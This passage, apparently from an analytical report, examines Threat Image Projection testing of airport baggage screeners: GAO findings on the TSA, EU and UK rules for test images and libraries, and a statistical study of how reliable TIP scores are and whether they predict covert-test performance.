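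TSA headquarters used the results it had for little besides maintaining the library. It had never systematically analysed them for national trends, because it regarded TIP mainly as a tool for local directors. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said their directors monitored the scores and used them to decide who needed training. These ten airports cannot represent the whole country, and the officials were reporting on their own compliance.

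### How the recommendations ended

In 2016 GAO recommended that the TSA make airports submit complete TIP results, by hand if necessary, and analyse the national data for trends that could improve training. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, agreed to both and said the TSA would compare the highest- and lowest-scoring airports and identify the types of threat screeners had the most trouble with.

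The TSA issued a directive and a handbook on TIP in October 2016, then sent each of its regions a list of the airports with missing results for that month. Four airports were on one region's list. Staff there obtained the results from three and found that the fourth had too few passengers to report any. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. The evidence shows that the TSA had a working procedure for finding missing data, but the follow-up it documented covered one month in one of its seven regions.

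In response to the second recommendation, the TSA reported in July 2017 that it had analysed several months of results and found TIP effective for keeping screeners vigilant but unsuitable for designing or updating their training. It would rely instead on covert tests, intelligence about threats and special sessions on reading X-ray images. GAO also closed this recommendation as implemented, because it had asked for an analysis and the TSA had done one.

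The TSA's stated reason was that TIP inserts threats into passengers' bags at random, which is a weak reason for ignoring national results. Differences between bags can distort one screener's score, but they should balance out over thousands of tests. If screeners nationwide missed one type of bomb in 40 per cent of tests and another in 10 per cent, the difference would be useful to anyone planning a training course. The TSA may have had better reasons that it could not publish. The public summary also included no figures to support the claim about vigilance.

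### What the TSA's other tests cover

The TSA has never relied on TIP alone. Its main tests of screeners and screening differ in where they take place and what a failure shows.

| Test | How it works | What a failure reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP | Fictional threats in X-ray images at a working checkpoint | The screener did not report a threat on the screen | Hand searches and pat-downs |
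| Annual proficiency review | A computer test of X-ray images, plus practical tasks away from passengers | The screener lacks a skill or does not know a procedure | Attention during an ordinary shift |
| Local covert test | A person recruited locally carries a test item through security or hides it in checked baggage | Screeners did not follow procedures or find the item | Faults in the equipment or the procedures |
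| "Red team" test | Agents from headquarters imitate current terrorist methods | Some part of the system let the item through | A reliable score for each screener |

The annual review certifies that screeners are competent but does little to rank them. GAO reported that in the first round, in 2003 and 2004, 96 per cent of screeners passed the 100-image X-ray test at the first attempt and 99.5 per cent passed eventually. The results also depend on who is marking. First-time pass rates for the whole review dipped in 2010, and TSA officials attributed the dip to stricter marking by the agency's own staff, who had taken over from an outside contractor.

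Local covert tests had a more serious problem. The TSA was running about 6,500 of them a year in 2015, when it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests at most of these airports, and TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. The officials suspected that screeners had often known about the tests. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted reported difficulty finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

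The TSA redesigned the programme in 2016 and sent teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. In 2019 GAO reported on about 15,600 tests from fiscal 2017 and the first half of fiscal 2018. The local teams still recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams, and the difference exceeded the TSA's limit in all three half-year periods. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within the limit.

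GAO's auditors saw some likely causes firsthand. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during a test, as was usual there. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also assembled their own test bags, partly from items they had bought, so the difficulty of the tests varied from place to place. Even so, the TSA was reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of screeners' performance.

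TIP avoids some of these problems, because screeners have no tester to recognise. But its settings can be altered, as they were in 1999, and its results also passed through local managers who had an interest in good scores. The TSA learned that its covert test results were inflated only by having outsiders repeat the tests. No public source describes a similar independent check on TIP.

Red team tests are harder for screeners to anticipate. Under rules introduced in 2016, the testers tell an airport's director only just before they begin, test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, before word can spread. They ran 280 tests at larger airports to see whether certain bombs in carry-on bags could get through. By September 2018, a new agency-wide process had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities the testers had submitted to it since 2015.

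The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whose office is outside the TSA, ran the best-known covert tests of the period in 2015. Testers carried items through checkpoints, and the failures to detect them led the TSA to retrain almost its entire workforce. The testers had hidden the items on their bodies, where a baggage X-ray would not show them, so the results provide no direct evidence about the accuracy of TIP scores.

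### What the public can find out now

The TSA does not appear to have published any account of how it uses TIP since its July 2017 statement. *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, still defines TIP as "an evaluation tool" and, like the 2002 rules, keeps the scores and threat images secret. But the definition could remain in the rules even if no one still acted on the scores.

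In April 2024, TSA officers still needed the skill that TIP tests. The agency's scanners drew a red box around suspected explosives, but officers had to find guns and knives themselves, according to Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* (2024).

Without knowing the target, outsiders cannot tell whether it is demanding or so low that almost everyone meets it. They also cannot find out whether hit rates have risen since 2004, whether remedial training improves them, or whether American screeners with high TIP scores do better in covert tests. The TSA has good security reasons for withholding much of this, but GAO has published the share of airports that sent no TIP results and the number of covert tests without identifying any checkpoint. The TSA could likewise publish the share of X-ray machines with TIP switched on and the typical number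 of test images used to calculate a monthly score.

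## The European Union's rules for the test images

The TSA governs TIP through internal policies, whereas the European Union has put many of its rules into a published law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which has applied in every member state since 1 February 2016. In the consolidated text of January 2023, point 12.5 of the annex sets out what a TIP system must do, and points 11.3 and 11.4 cover how screeners train and renew their certificates. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), in force since 22 March 2026, amended other parts of the annex but not these points.

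The three points set conditions for airports that use TIP but do not require airports to install it. Several of the conditions address problems that American auditors had found in 1999.

### Keeping screeners from guessing

Threat items must be evenly distributed within the images, not in a fixed position. If guns always appeared in the middle of the bag, screeners would learn to look there first, and a high score would be little evidence that they also search the corners. The software can meet this rule for FTIs by choosing positions at random, but in a CTI the threat is already part of the picture, so whoever makes the library has to vary the positions.

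The screener must get no sign that a test image is coming or is on the screen until the message that follows the decision. Such a sign could easily be accidental, since screeners would soon notice if a machine froze for a moment whenever the software merged an item into a bag. TIP must also not impair the normal functioning of the equipment, and software that clears simple images without a screener must not clear test images.

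The published rules are weaker on timing. Airports must be able to set the percentage of test images, but point 12.5 specifies no value and does not require the gaps between tests to vary. In 1999, operators chose to show a test after every third bag, a setting that puts no sign on the screen. A national authority could still object to such a setting under its general duty to make sure TIP is correctly configured.

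### Four messages

Screeners get a message in four situations: when they report a test image, when they miss one, when they report a threat in a bag with no test image, and when the software visibly fails to project an image. Fobes and Neiderman's 1998 design has the same four. Screeners get no message when they correctly clear an ordinary bag, which makes sense because they do it thousands of times.

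The message prevents a false alarm over a passenger with no gun after a hit, and shows the screener what went wrong after a miss. In both cases, it must appear with the test image so that the screener can see what the item was and where. If the software added nothing, the message means that the suspicious object is really in the bag. After a failed projection, the message keeps the screener from searching for something that only flashed onto the screen.

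The feedback message must not cover the image of the bag, and it stays on the screen until the screener clears it. A busy screener therefore cannot overlook the message and can still see the real bag, which needs a separate decision.

### Whose result it is, and how long it lasts

Screeners must use a unique identifier to access a machine with TIP, which rules out shared numbers like those that helped delay the FAA's validation. But point 12.5 does not mention a passcode, or a new login each time screeners change places. A screener who took over a colleague's session would add their own hits and misses to the colleague's score.

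The system must be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months, in a form that can be used for reports. That is four times the capacity of the 1998 design, and it covers two of the half-yearly evaluations that EU law now requires. Screeners are recertified every three years, so an employer who wants the full record between recertifications may have to save older results elsewhere.

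### Extra conditions for ready-made bags

An airport may use CTIs only if its screeners cannot see the bags going into the machine and cannot determine that a CTI "is or might be projected". This rules out CTIs at traditional checkpoints, where screeners can see the bags. The rule does not depend on the type of baggage, so airports could use CTIs in cabin baggage screening when the screener works in another room.

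Read literally, the words "or might be" could not be satisfied, because screeners know that their machines run TIP. The words probably mean that nothing about a particular moment or image should make a CTI more likely. On that reading, a schedule that screeners could work out by counting, such as one test after every third bag, would break the rule for CTIs, but the looser wording for FTIs might allow it.

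The TIP system and the size of its library must also "reasonably ensure" that a screener does not see the same CTI twice within 12 months. A CTI is identical each time it is shown, so a screener could recognise the suitcase without looking for the bomb, whereas an FTI appears in a different bag each time.

A large library does not solve this by itself. If the software draws n tests at random from N images, the expected number of repeats is roughly

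n² ÷ 2N

as long as n is much smaller than N. A screener who sees 700 CTIs a year from a library of 6,000 would get about 40 repeats. Even a library of 100,000 would usually produce two or three. But if the software keeps track of what each screener has seen, 700 images are enough for a year without repeats. This is presumably why the rule covers the TIP system as well as the library.

The 12-month limit on repeats applies to the whole combined threat image (CTI) rather than to the threat inside it. With Hofer and Schwaninger's hold baggage library, a screener could have seen the same bomb in eight different bags in a year without seeing any CTI twice. The original rules exempted explosives detection systems used only for hold baggage from this limit until 1 January 2019.

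### Who controls the settings

Only authorised persons may access the means of managing TIP, and every system must have a TIP administrator who is responsible for its configuration. Restricting access was not enough in 1999, when operators obtained the passwords. Naming an administrator also makes someone accountable for the settings, so an inspector knows whom to ask if, for example, a machine suddenly shows a test image with every third bag.

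The regulation divides the other duties between several parties.

| Who | Duties |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Provides a concept of operations, which describes how to use the equipment |
| Airport or other user of the equipment | Ensures that the equipment meets the standards, and uses it as the manufacturer describes |
| TIP administrator | Manages the configuration of the TIP system |
| National authority | Regularly monitors TIP and ensures correct settings, realistic and relevant test images, and up-to-date libraries |

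The user's duty has become stricter. The 2015 text required only "reasonable steps" to ensure that equipment met the standards, and a 2020 amendment removed that qualification.

The authority's duty is the most important safeguard in the table, because it involves someone other than the employers of the staff TIP scores. An EU authority may not let companies run TIP as they see fit, which the FAA allowed in 1999. It must also take responsibility for the quality of the images, though the published rules include no measure of whether an image is realistic.

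Point 12.5 leaves out details that affect how well this works. It does not define "regularly", require a log of changes to the settings, oblige the authority to publish its findings, or specify who employs the administrator. An administrator who works for the screening company has the same interest in good scores as the managers who chose the insertion rates in 1999.

### TIP in place of scheduled training

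Everyone who operates X-ray or EDS equipment must have regular training and testing in recognising threats. Point 11.4.1 lets an airport provide this in a classroom or on a computer, or through TIP during ordinary work.

| Form of training | Images | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom or computer, with a general library | At least 1,000 images of at least 250 threat articles | At least 6 hours in every six months |
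| Classroom or computer, with a library based on misses | The TIP images that screeners miss most often, plus images of recently captured threat articles; each screener trains on them only once in three years | At least 6 hours in every six months |
| TIP at work | At least 6,000 images of at least 1,500 threat articles | At least a third of working hours on equipment with TIP |

Both the general library and the TIP library must show each article in a variety of orientations, because a pistol seen from above looks very different from one seen along the barrel. They must also include component parts, since an attacker may carry a bomb in pieces. At their minimum sizes, both libraries average four images per article, but the TIP library has six times as many articles.

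The breadth makes it harder for screeners to do well just by memorising the library, but it is also hard to achieve. The two libraries at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study had about 250 items each, together only a third of the required number, so TIP there could not have replaced scheduled training under this rule.

The requirement on working hours exists because screeners spend part of their shifts searching bags by hand or checking passengers, and TIP can train them only while they are at the screen.

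The published rule sets no minimum number of tests. A screener who inspected 4,000 bags in six months at an insertion rate of 1 per cent would see 40 test images. At 15 seconds each, that is ten minutes of practice with threats in place of six hours. Even the 345 tests that the average screener took at Buser and colleagues' airport would take less than an hour and a half. TIP practice happens among real passengers' bags and at unexpected moments, which is hard to reproduce at a training computer, but the airport should not treat TIP and computer training as equivalent merely because the image library is large enough.

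Using commonly missed TIP images in the classroom looks like a better way to combine testing and training, because TIP identifies the difficult items during ordinary work and screeners then get time to study them. EU law allows a use of TIP results that the TSA rejected in 2017.

### From half-yearly results to recertification

A new screener must pass a standardised image interpretation test before receiving a certificate. Anyone operating X-ray or EDS equipment must recertify at least every three years by retaking the standardised test and undergoing "an evaluation of operational performance". Screeners who do not recertify within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose the right to do the work.

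It makes sense to combine the standardised test with an evaluation of operational performance, because the test, like any classroom test, is weak evidence of how a screener performs on an ordinary shift. TIP is an obvious source of evidence about operational performance, but point 11.3 does not name it or explain how to measure that performance.

TIP results can also be used under point 11.4.2, which since 2019 has required an evaluation of each screener's performance every six months. The employer must give the screener the results, record them, and use them to find weaknesses and adapt later training and testing. The results "may be taken into consideration" at recertification. Under the 2015 text, screeners already had to receive their test results, but nobody had to use the results to adapt training.

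Because the published text says "may", national authorities have wide discretion over how they use TIP results. The text appears to allow one authority to give heavy weight to two years of poor results when a screener applies to recertify, and another to ignore them and rely on a supervisor's observations. Unlike the FAA's plan for companies, the EU system certifies individuals, but it does not specify how much their TIP scores should count.

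The duty to adapt training to each screener's weaknesses is also hard to meet when TIP is the only form of training, because tailoring practice to each screener conflicts with testing them fairly. Extra practice on a separate computer would avoid the problem.

### What the published rules omit

Further requirements for TIP are in Commission Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005, which the European Commission addressed to the member states and did not publish. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission adopts measures containing sensitive security information separately. National authorities may show classified requirements to equipment manufacturers that need to know them.

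The published points do not specify how often test images must appear, the mix of bombs, guns and knives, or a time limit for pressing the button. They also do not explain how to treat false alarms, and they set no minimum hit rate or specific penalty for a low hit rate. The decision may cover some of this, and member states can add stricter requirements in their own programmes.

The EU has a good case for keeping the mix of threats secret, as the United States has for its scores. The case is weaker for the minimum number of tests behind a screener's score, or for how often an authority must inspect the settings. Neither would help an attacker much, and without the minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether a half-yearly evaluation rests on 400 tests or 40.

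### The United Kingdom's approved libraries

The United Kingdom kept the EU regulation in its domestic law after leaving the Union, but it controls the images more directly. Since August 2016 the Department for Transport has published a list of the libraries that airports may install, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016). Operators have to check with the manufacturer that their X-ray machine can use the library.

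Conventional X-ray machines need no specific approval from the Department for Transport, according to its *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013), but the department describes the TIP library as "controlled and defined by the department". In this respect, the government regulates the test more closely than the conventional machine used for it.

The system became stricter in 2024. Every library used to screen cabin baggage with explosives detection equipment now needs approval, according to *Threat Image Projection* by the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British aviation regulator. The defence company QinetiQ assesses the libraries for the CAA and the department. An approval expires unless the library's owner changes 10 per cent of the images and has the library approved again. This adds new threats, but some images could remain for a long time, because changing the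 whole library would take ten renewals even if the owner always replaced the oldest images.

In *Threat Image Projection Guidance*, Hughes (2016) limited the Department for Transport's planned guidance to cabin baggage libraries. The department did not change the published list to include hold baggage libraries until April 2026, when it added a provisional approval for one from the manufacturer Rapiscan.

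Central approval prevents a screening company from choosing an easy set of images for its own staff. It also makes scores from different airports easier to compare, if they use the same library and settings. But a flaw in a widely used library, or a leak of its images, would affect every airport that has installed it.

Approving the images does not protect the settings, and Britain has separate rules for the software. An airport may add TIP components from a company other than the X-ray machine's manufacturer, but these also need approval. The assessors who test them must be based in the United Kingdom and must not make or sell such products, or intend to. They must tell the CAA in advance when they will carry out an assessment, and report any change that might create a conflict of interest. Their independence is limited, because the airport or manufacturer seeking approval hires them and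 agrees the price. The CAA says the airport must check the system every day once it is in place.

Britain is making its version of these rules less public. It has revoked the chapter containing point 12.5 and moved the rules it wanted to keep into an unpublished direction. The chapter on training and certification will follow on 25 January 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations* (2026). The department expects the requirements to stay largely the same, and argues that publishing the direction would help hostile actors get around security. Parliament receives an annual report on how many such directions the government has issued, but that is not enough information to judge whether the rules for TIP are any good.

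## What 1.2 million test images at one European airport showed about the score

The published EU rules do not specify how many test images a screener's half-yearly evaluation needs. Buser and colleagues calculated a number using a European airport's records from July 2015 to June 2019. They also checked whether screeners with high TIP scores found more of the real objects that testers carried through the checkpoint. They knew of only one earlier study of how reliable TIP scores are, and its results for cabin baggage were poor.

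### The records

The data cover 1,199,838 test images and 728 screeners. All the images were FTIs, shown in 2.9 per cent of cabin bags. Half of the results came from machines that show a bag from one angle and half from machines that show it from two. Neither type detected explosives automatically, so the screeners had no alarm to help them.

Each type of machine had its own library. Bombs made up 60 to 65 per cent of the images, and the rest were guns, knives and other items, so a screener's hit rate mostly reflected how well that screener found bombs.

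### Separating ability from luck

Buser and colleagues used a model from psychological testing that splits every score into two parts:

X = T + e

X is the hit rate that the airport measures. T is the hit rate the screener would have over an endless run of tests, and e is error, such as the luck of getting a knife in a nearly empty bag. If error is unrelated to ability, the variance of the scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the sum of the variances of the two parts. Reliability is the true part of that sum:

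reliability = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of e)

At a reliability of 0.7, real differences between screeners account for 70 per cent of the variance in their scores, and luck accounts for the rest. Textbooks on testing recommend at least 0.7 for a first impression or for comparing groups. If a result has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and preferably more than 0.9.

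Nobody can observe T directly, so Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing two sets of tests from each screener. They sorted each screener's tests by time and paired the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. They then drew some of the pairs at random and put one test from each pair in one set and its partner in the other. This gave every screener two hit rates from the same period. The two rates would match if scores depended only on ability and would be unrelated if they depended only on luck, so the correlation between them across all screeners estimates reliability. Because a single split could give an unusual result by chance, they repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

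This gives the reliability of a test as long as one pile. The Spearman–Brown formula, published in 1910, converts it to other lengths:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises its reliability to 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. A longer test is more reliable because good and bad luck increasingly cancel out while the real differences between people stay the same.

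The formula was made for tests in which everyone answers comparable questions, so it might not have worked for TIP. Each TIP image combines a threat with a different bag, the libraries change, and a screener may get better or worse within six months. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the formula's predictions with the reliabilities they measured for sets of 5 to 50 images. The two agreed closely in all eight half-years.

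### How many images a score needs

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. To find the number for a higher target, the formula can be solved for k:

k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) ÷ (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

For a target of 0.8, k is 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.71, and 1.71 × 93 is about 159 images. For 0.9, k is 3.86, which gives about 359. The published figure is 357, probably because the 93 is itself rounded up.

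The numbers for that half-year also fit a simpler rule, in which n is the number of images:

reliability = n ÷ (n + 40)

A score based on 40 images would have a reliability of 0.5, so half of the variance in screeners' scores would be due to chance. The published EU rules appear to allow a half-yearly evaluation based on so few images.

The requirement grew over the four years.

| Half-year | Images for 0.7 | Images for 0.8 | Images for 0.9 | Screeners with too few for 0.8 |
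|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2015 | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| July to December 2017 | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| January to June 2019 | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

In the last half-year, no screener at the airport saw 728 test images, and more than half saw fewer than the 189 needed for 0.7.

The larger numbers in the table are less certain than they look. Buser and colleagues calculated the correlations from piles of only ten images, to keep as many screeners as possible in the analysis, and then used the formula to extrapolate to piles up to 70 times as large. The very small standard errors they reported for the correlations cover only the randomness of the splitting, so a different group of screeners could have given somewhat different numbers. Their summary, that about 100 images are enough for 0.7 if the average hit rate is below 90 per cent, is better supported than the figure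 of 728.

### Why the requirement doubled

The average hit rate rose during the study and passed 90 per cent after the fifth half-year. Because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, they bunched near the top, which is known as a ceiling effect.

Suppose that two screeners have true hit rates of 80 and 90 per cent. With 100 test images each, luck typically moves their scores by 3 or 4 percentage points, so the 10-point gap will usually show. If they later improve to 92 and 96 per cent, luck moves their scores by only 2 or 3 points, but the gap shrinks to 4 points and is much easier to miss. At the airport, too, the random error in scores became smaller, but the differences between screeners shrank even faster, so reliability fell.

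The average number of tests per screener also fell, from about 340 in the first half-year to about 195 in the last, as more people worked part of the time in other areas or on new machines outside the study. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of an average screener's half-yearly score fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7. The airport could have kept issuing half-yearly scores without anyone noticing that they had become a much weaker basis for decisions about individuals.

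Buser and colleagues could not tell why hit rates rose. Training, experience and better recruitment may have made the screeners more skilled, or the screeners may have come to recognise the test images. If they had become more skilled, the low reliability would be a side effect of that improvement and would matter little, since there is little point in ranking people who are all good at the job. If they had only learned the images, the scores would overstate their skill and be less useful for ranking them, with no gain in security. Comparing the scores with covert tests year by year might have helped to settle this, but the study gives a single covert-test average for all four years.

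The simplest remedy is to make the test harder. Buser and colleagues advise airports to watch the average hit rate and, as it approaches 90 per cent, replace more of the fictional threats that nearly everyone finds.

An airport can also collect more tests by raising the insertion rate or evaluating screeners over a longer period. In the last half-year, though, the average screener would have needed a test in more than one bag in ten to reach 728. A longer period doesn't require more frequent tests, but a screener who has become worse since the spring may still have a good average in the autumn.

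### What this means for retraining individuals

The uncertainty in a single score depends on the reliability r and the standard deviation of the scores:

standard error = standard deviation of X × √(1 − r)

Even a fairly reliable score leaves doubt about a screener's true hit rate. If the true rates at an airport have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the score has a reliability of 0.7, a measured rate of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 74 to 86 per cent. At a reliability of 0.9, the range is about 77 to 83 per cent. In both cases, a manager with a pass mark of 82 per cent could not be sure that the screener's true rate was below it.

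Suppose instead that the airport sends the lowest-scoring tenth of its screeners to retraining. If abilities and errors both follow a normal curve, the proportion of those screeners who really belong to the weakest tenth is as follows.

| Reliability of the score | Really in the weakest tenth |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 60% |
| 0.8 | about 68% |
| 0.9 | about 78% |

At the minimum of 0.7, about four in ten of the people sent to retraining would be there partly through bad luck, and an equal number of weaker colleagues would be missed. Most of those wrongly chosen would still be below average, and a few hours of extra practice would not harm them. Losing a bonus or a certificate is more serious, and even 0.9 would leave many mistakes in those decisions.

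Managers could reduce the mistakes by following up a low score with a second measure, such as a classroom test, and acting only if both results are poor. They could also require a minimum number of test images before judging anyone, but at this airport a minimum of 100 would have left between 15 and 25 per cent of screeners without a usable score in any given half-year.

### The earlier study of cabin and hold baggage

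Hofer and Schwaninger had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about cabin baggage in 2005. They compared each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. For the 333 cabin baggage screeners, the correlation was 0.19 after one month and only 0.33 after seven. It rose to at most 0.58 when they compared consecutive periods of up to three months. For 74 hold baggage screeners, the even-odd correlation was 0.70 after one month, above 0.9 after six months and 0.94 after sixteen.

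These correlations understate the reliability of the whole record because each gives the reliability of a score based on only half of the tests, and Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for that. The Spearman–Brown formula raises the seven-month correlation for cabin baggage from 0.33 to about 0.5 and the one-month correlation for hold baggage from 0.70 to about 0.82. The cabin scores are still too unreliable for judging individual screeners.

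They offered two explanations for the difference. The first was that the cabin screeners were already finding nearly everything, whereas the hold library was harder. The second was that the hold screeners had practised on different images from those in the test. The hold system also used CTIs, which vary less by chance than the FTIs in the cabin system.

The newer data favour the first explanation. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied also projected threats at random into passengers' bags, and its scores reached a reliability of 0.7 with about 100 images. If the cabin screeners of 2005 inspected bags at the same pace, they saw about 280 test images in seven months, which would have given a reliability of almost 0.9 under the conditions of late 2015. Random placement adds noise, but enough images average it out. When all screeners find nearly every threat, an airport cannot realistically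 show enough images to rank them.

### Whether high scorers find real objects

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting flaws in the projected images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the TIP scores with the results of the airport's covert tests. They used only tests with the prohibited item in the baggage, since an X-ray image of a bag cannot show an item hidden on a person.

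For each covert test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results from the half-years before and after it. They estimated how the odds of finding the item changed with the TIP score, controlling for the type of item, the checkpoint, the type of machine and the difficulty of the test. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the tests. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate was associated with about 1.46 times the odds of finding the item.

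Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the ratio can be turned into a percentage:

odds at 79 per cent: 0.79 ÷ 0.21 = 3.76

odds one standard deviation higher: 3.76 × 1.46 = 5.5

chance of finding the item: 5.5 ÷ 6.5 = 85 per cent

A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on TIP would thus find about 85 of 100 real items, and one who scored one standard deviation below average would find about 72. The margin of error for the first figure runs from about 82 to 87. The difference between the two screeners is real, and it would be hard to explain if TIP measured only skill at spotting fakes. It is also modest, since the better screener would still miss about 15 items in 100.

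The paper contains some small inconsistencies. The odds ratio is 1.463 in the table of results and 1.481 in the text, though the underlying coefficient fits 1.463 and both round to the same 85 per cent. The number of covert tests is 1,184 in some places and 1,194 in another, and the number of screeners is 468 or 474. There is a larger mismatch in the counts for guns, bombs, knives and other items, which add up to 1,483, about 300 more than either total for covert tests. Perhaps these counts include tests that the researchers later excluded, such as those with the item on the tester's body, but outsiders cannot check because the data are confidential.

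Buser and colleagues use the word "predict" for this result, but some of the TIP results came after the covert test, when the airport had already discussed the outcome with the screener. A screener who had just missed a bomb might have been more careful for months, which would have weakened the link between the two results. A cleaner study would test how well earlier TIP scores alone predict later covert test results.

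An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, from 2017, compared TIP with covert tests while evaluating a mobile game as a way to assess screeners. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff's team found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another, and concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear.

A missing correlation between TIP scores and covert test results is weaker evidence against TIP than it may seem, because covert tests are a very noisy measure of a person. GAO warned in 2005 that they could not be the only measure of an individual screener's performance. Screeners at the European airport averaged two and a half pass-or-fail results each. If their true chances of finding the item vary with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, even a perfect measure of ability would have a correlation of only about 0.26 with those results. A small study could easily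 miss a correlation that weak. The larger study is therefore the better evidence, but it covers only one airport, and nobody appears to have published a similar comparison from another.

### A ranking of screeners, not a share of bombs found

TIP hit rates at the airport were higher than the detection rate in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener with a TIP score of 90 per cent should not be expected to find 90 per cent of real threats, which are harder to detect on average.

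One reason is that the software often puts a threat into a bag with little else in it, whereas an attacker would probably choose a cluttered one. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out low-complexity bags, the detection rate for TIP images fell by about 10 percentage points. Visible flaws in the images raised the rate by only about one point.

If real threats are harder for everyone to find, TIP scores can rank screeners correctly but overstate the share of real threats each one finds. Suppose three screeners have TIP scores of 95, 90 and 80 per cent, and real items cut everyone's odds of detection by the same factor. If the middle screener finds 79 per cent of the real items, the other two find about 89 and 63 per cent. Anyone who read the TIP scores as the share of bombs that the checkpoint stops would be too optimistic about all three screeners, especially the weakest.

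There is no single detection rate for real threats either, because detection depends heavily on how well someone has hidden the item. The airport graded its covert tests by complexity. In the statistical model, a screener with an average TIP score had an 82 per cent chance of finding a gun under the reference conditions at the lowest complexity, 61 per cent at the next level and 35 per cent at the highest. A TIP score one standard deviation higher raised the last figure only to about 44 per cent, still far below the average screener's 82 per cent in the easiest tests.

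These differences may be somewhat exaggerated. The airport's quality control team reviewed the difficulty of each test again once they knew the outcome, and knowing that someone failed a test can make it seem harder. But this bias would have to be large to produce a gap of that size.

A TIP score is therefore more useful for deciding who needs help, or for checking whether a group has improved on the same images, than for telling a minister or an airline how safe the checkpoint is. To measure safety, airports need covert tests that include difficult items.

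### What the score leaves out

Buser and colleagues had no proper false alarm rate, as is usual with FTIs, so all the results above concern only the hit rate.

In *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* (2004), Hofer and Schwaninger noted that regulators sometimes preferred to use the hit rate to judge screeners on TIP data, although an anxious screener can raise it by rejecting most bags.

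Consider a screener with 90 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms, and a colleague with 80 and 5 per cent. On TIP, the first looks clearly better. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, after converting both to z values, gives their d′:

first screener: 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.1

second screener: 0.84 − (−1.64) = 2.5

By this measure, the second screener is better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the TIP ranking puts the two in the wrong order. Out of every 1,000 harmless bags, the first screener would send 200 to be searched and the second would send 50.

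However, d′ tends to be unfairly low for cautious screeners. In the experiment where it fell, Sterchi and colleagues asked screeners to work normally in one part, and in another to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten of the 31 screeners, who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate for familiar types of threat rose from 79 to 90 per cent and the false alarm rate rose from 9 to 25 per cent, while d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01.

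Eye-tracking suggested that they had not searched the images any better under the stricter instruction. They looked at the threat about as often under both instructions, but were more willing to reject what they saw under the stricter one. Their median time to correctly clear a harmless bag also rose from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds.

The problem with d′ is that it assumes dangerous and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. In reality, dangerous bags vary more, perhaps because some threats are obvious and others are very hard to recognise. The second measure that Sterchi and colleagues recommend, called dₐ, allows for this:

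dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × (z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate))

With s = 1, dₐ equals d′, and for X-ray images they suggest also trying s = 0.5. Their experiment used s = 0.6, and dₐ rose only from 2.03 to 2.08 when the screeners became more cautious. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, also found dₐ to be a valid measure in an experiment that varied the share of bags with a threat.

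For the two screeners above, dₐ with s = 0.5 is 2.15 for the first and 2.10 for the second, so they are about equally able. The second screener's advantage depended on the choice of measure, but neither measure supports the first screener's ten-point lead on TIP, which comes from a greater willingness to stop bags.

A screener can have a low score for two reasons, and an airport should respond differently to each. One who does not recognise a bomb in an X-ray image needs training. One who recognises suspicious shapes but lets them through, perhaps to keep the queue moving, needs a different instruction or more time, and lessons in what bombs look like would be largely wasted. The hit rate does not show which problem a screener has. A screener threatened with retraining could also raise it without learning anything, just by stopping more bags. In the experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, stopping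 more bags raised the hit rate by 11 percentage points. If screeners' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, that increase would move an average screener up by about two standard deviations.

The hit rate has some value as a stand-in for d′. The two had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.78 in computer tests that Hofer and Schwaninger gave to 62 people in 2002 and 2003. People who found more bombs usually discriminated better, though some of the agreement is automatic because d′ is calculated partly from the hit rate. The people tested also had nothing to gain from pressing the button more often, as screeners might if an employer used the hit rate to decide who kept a bonus.

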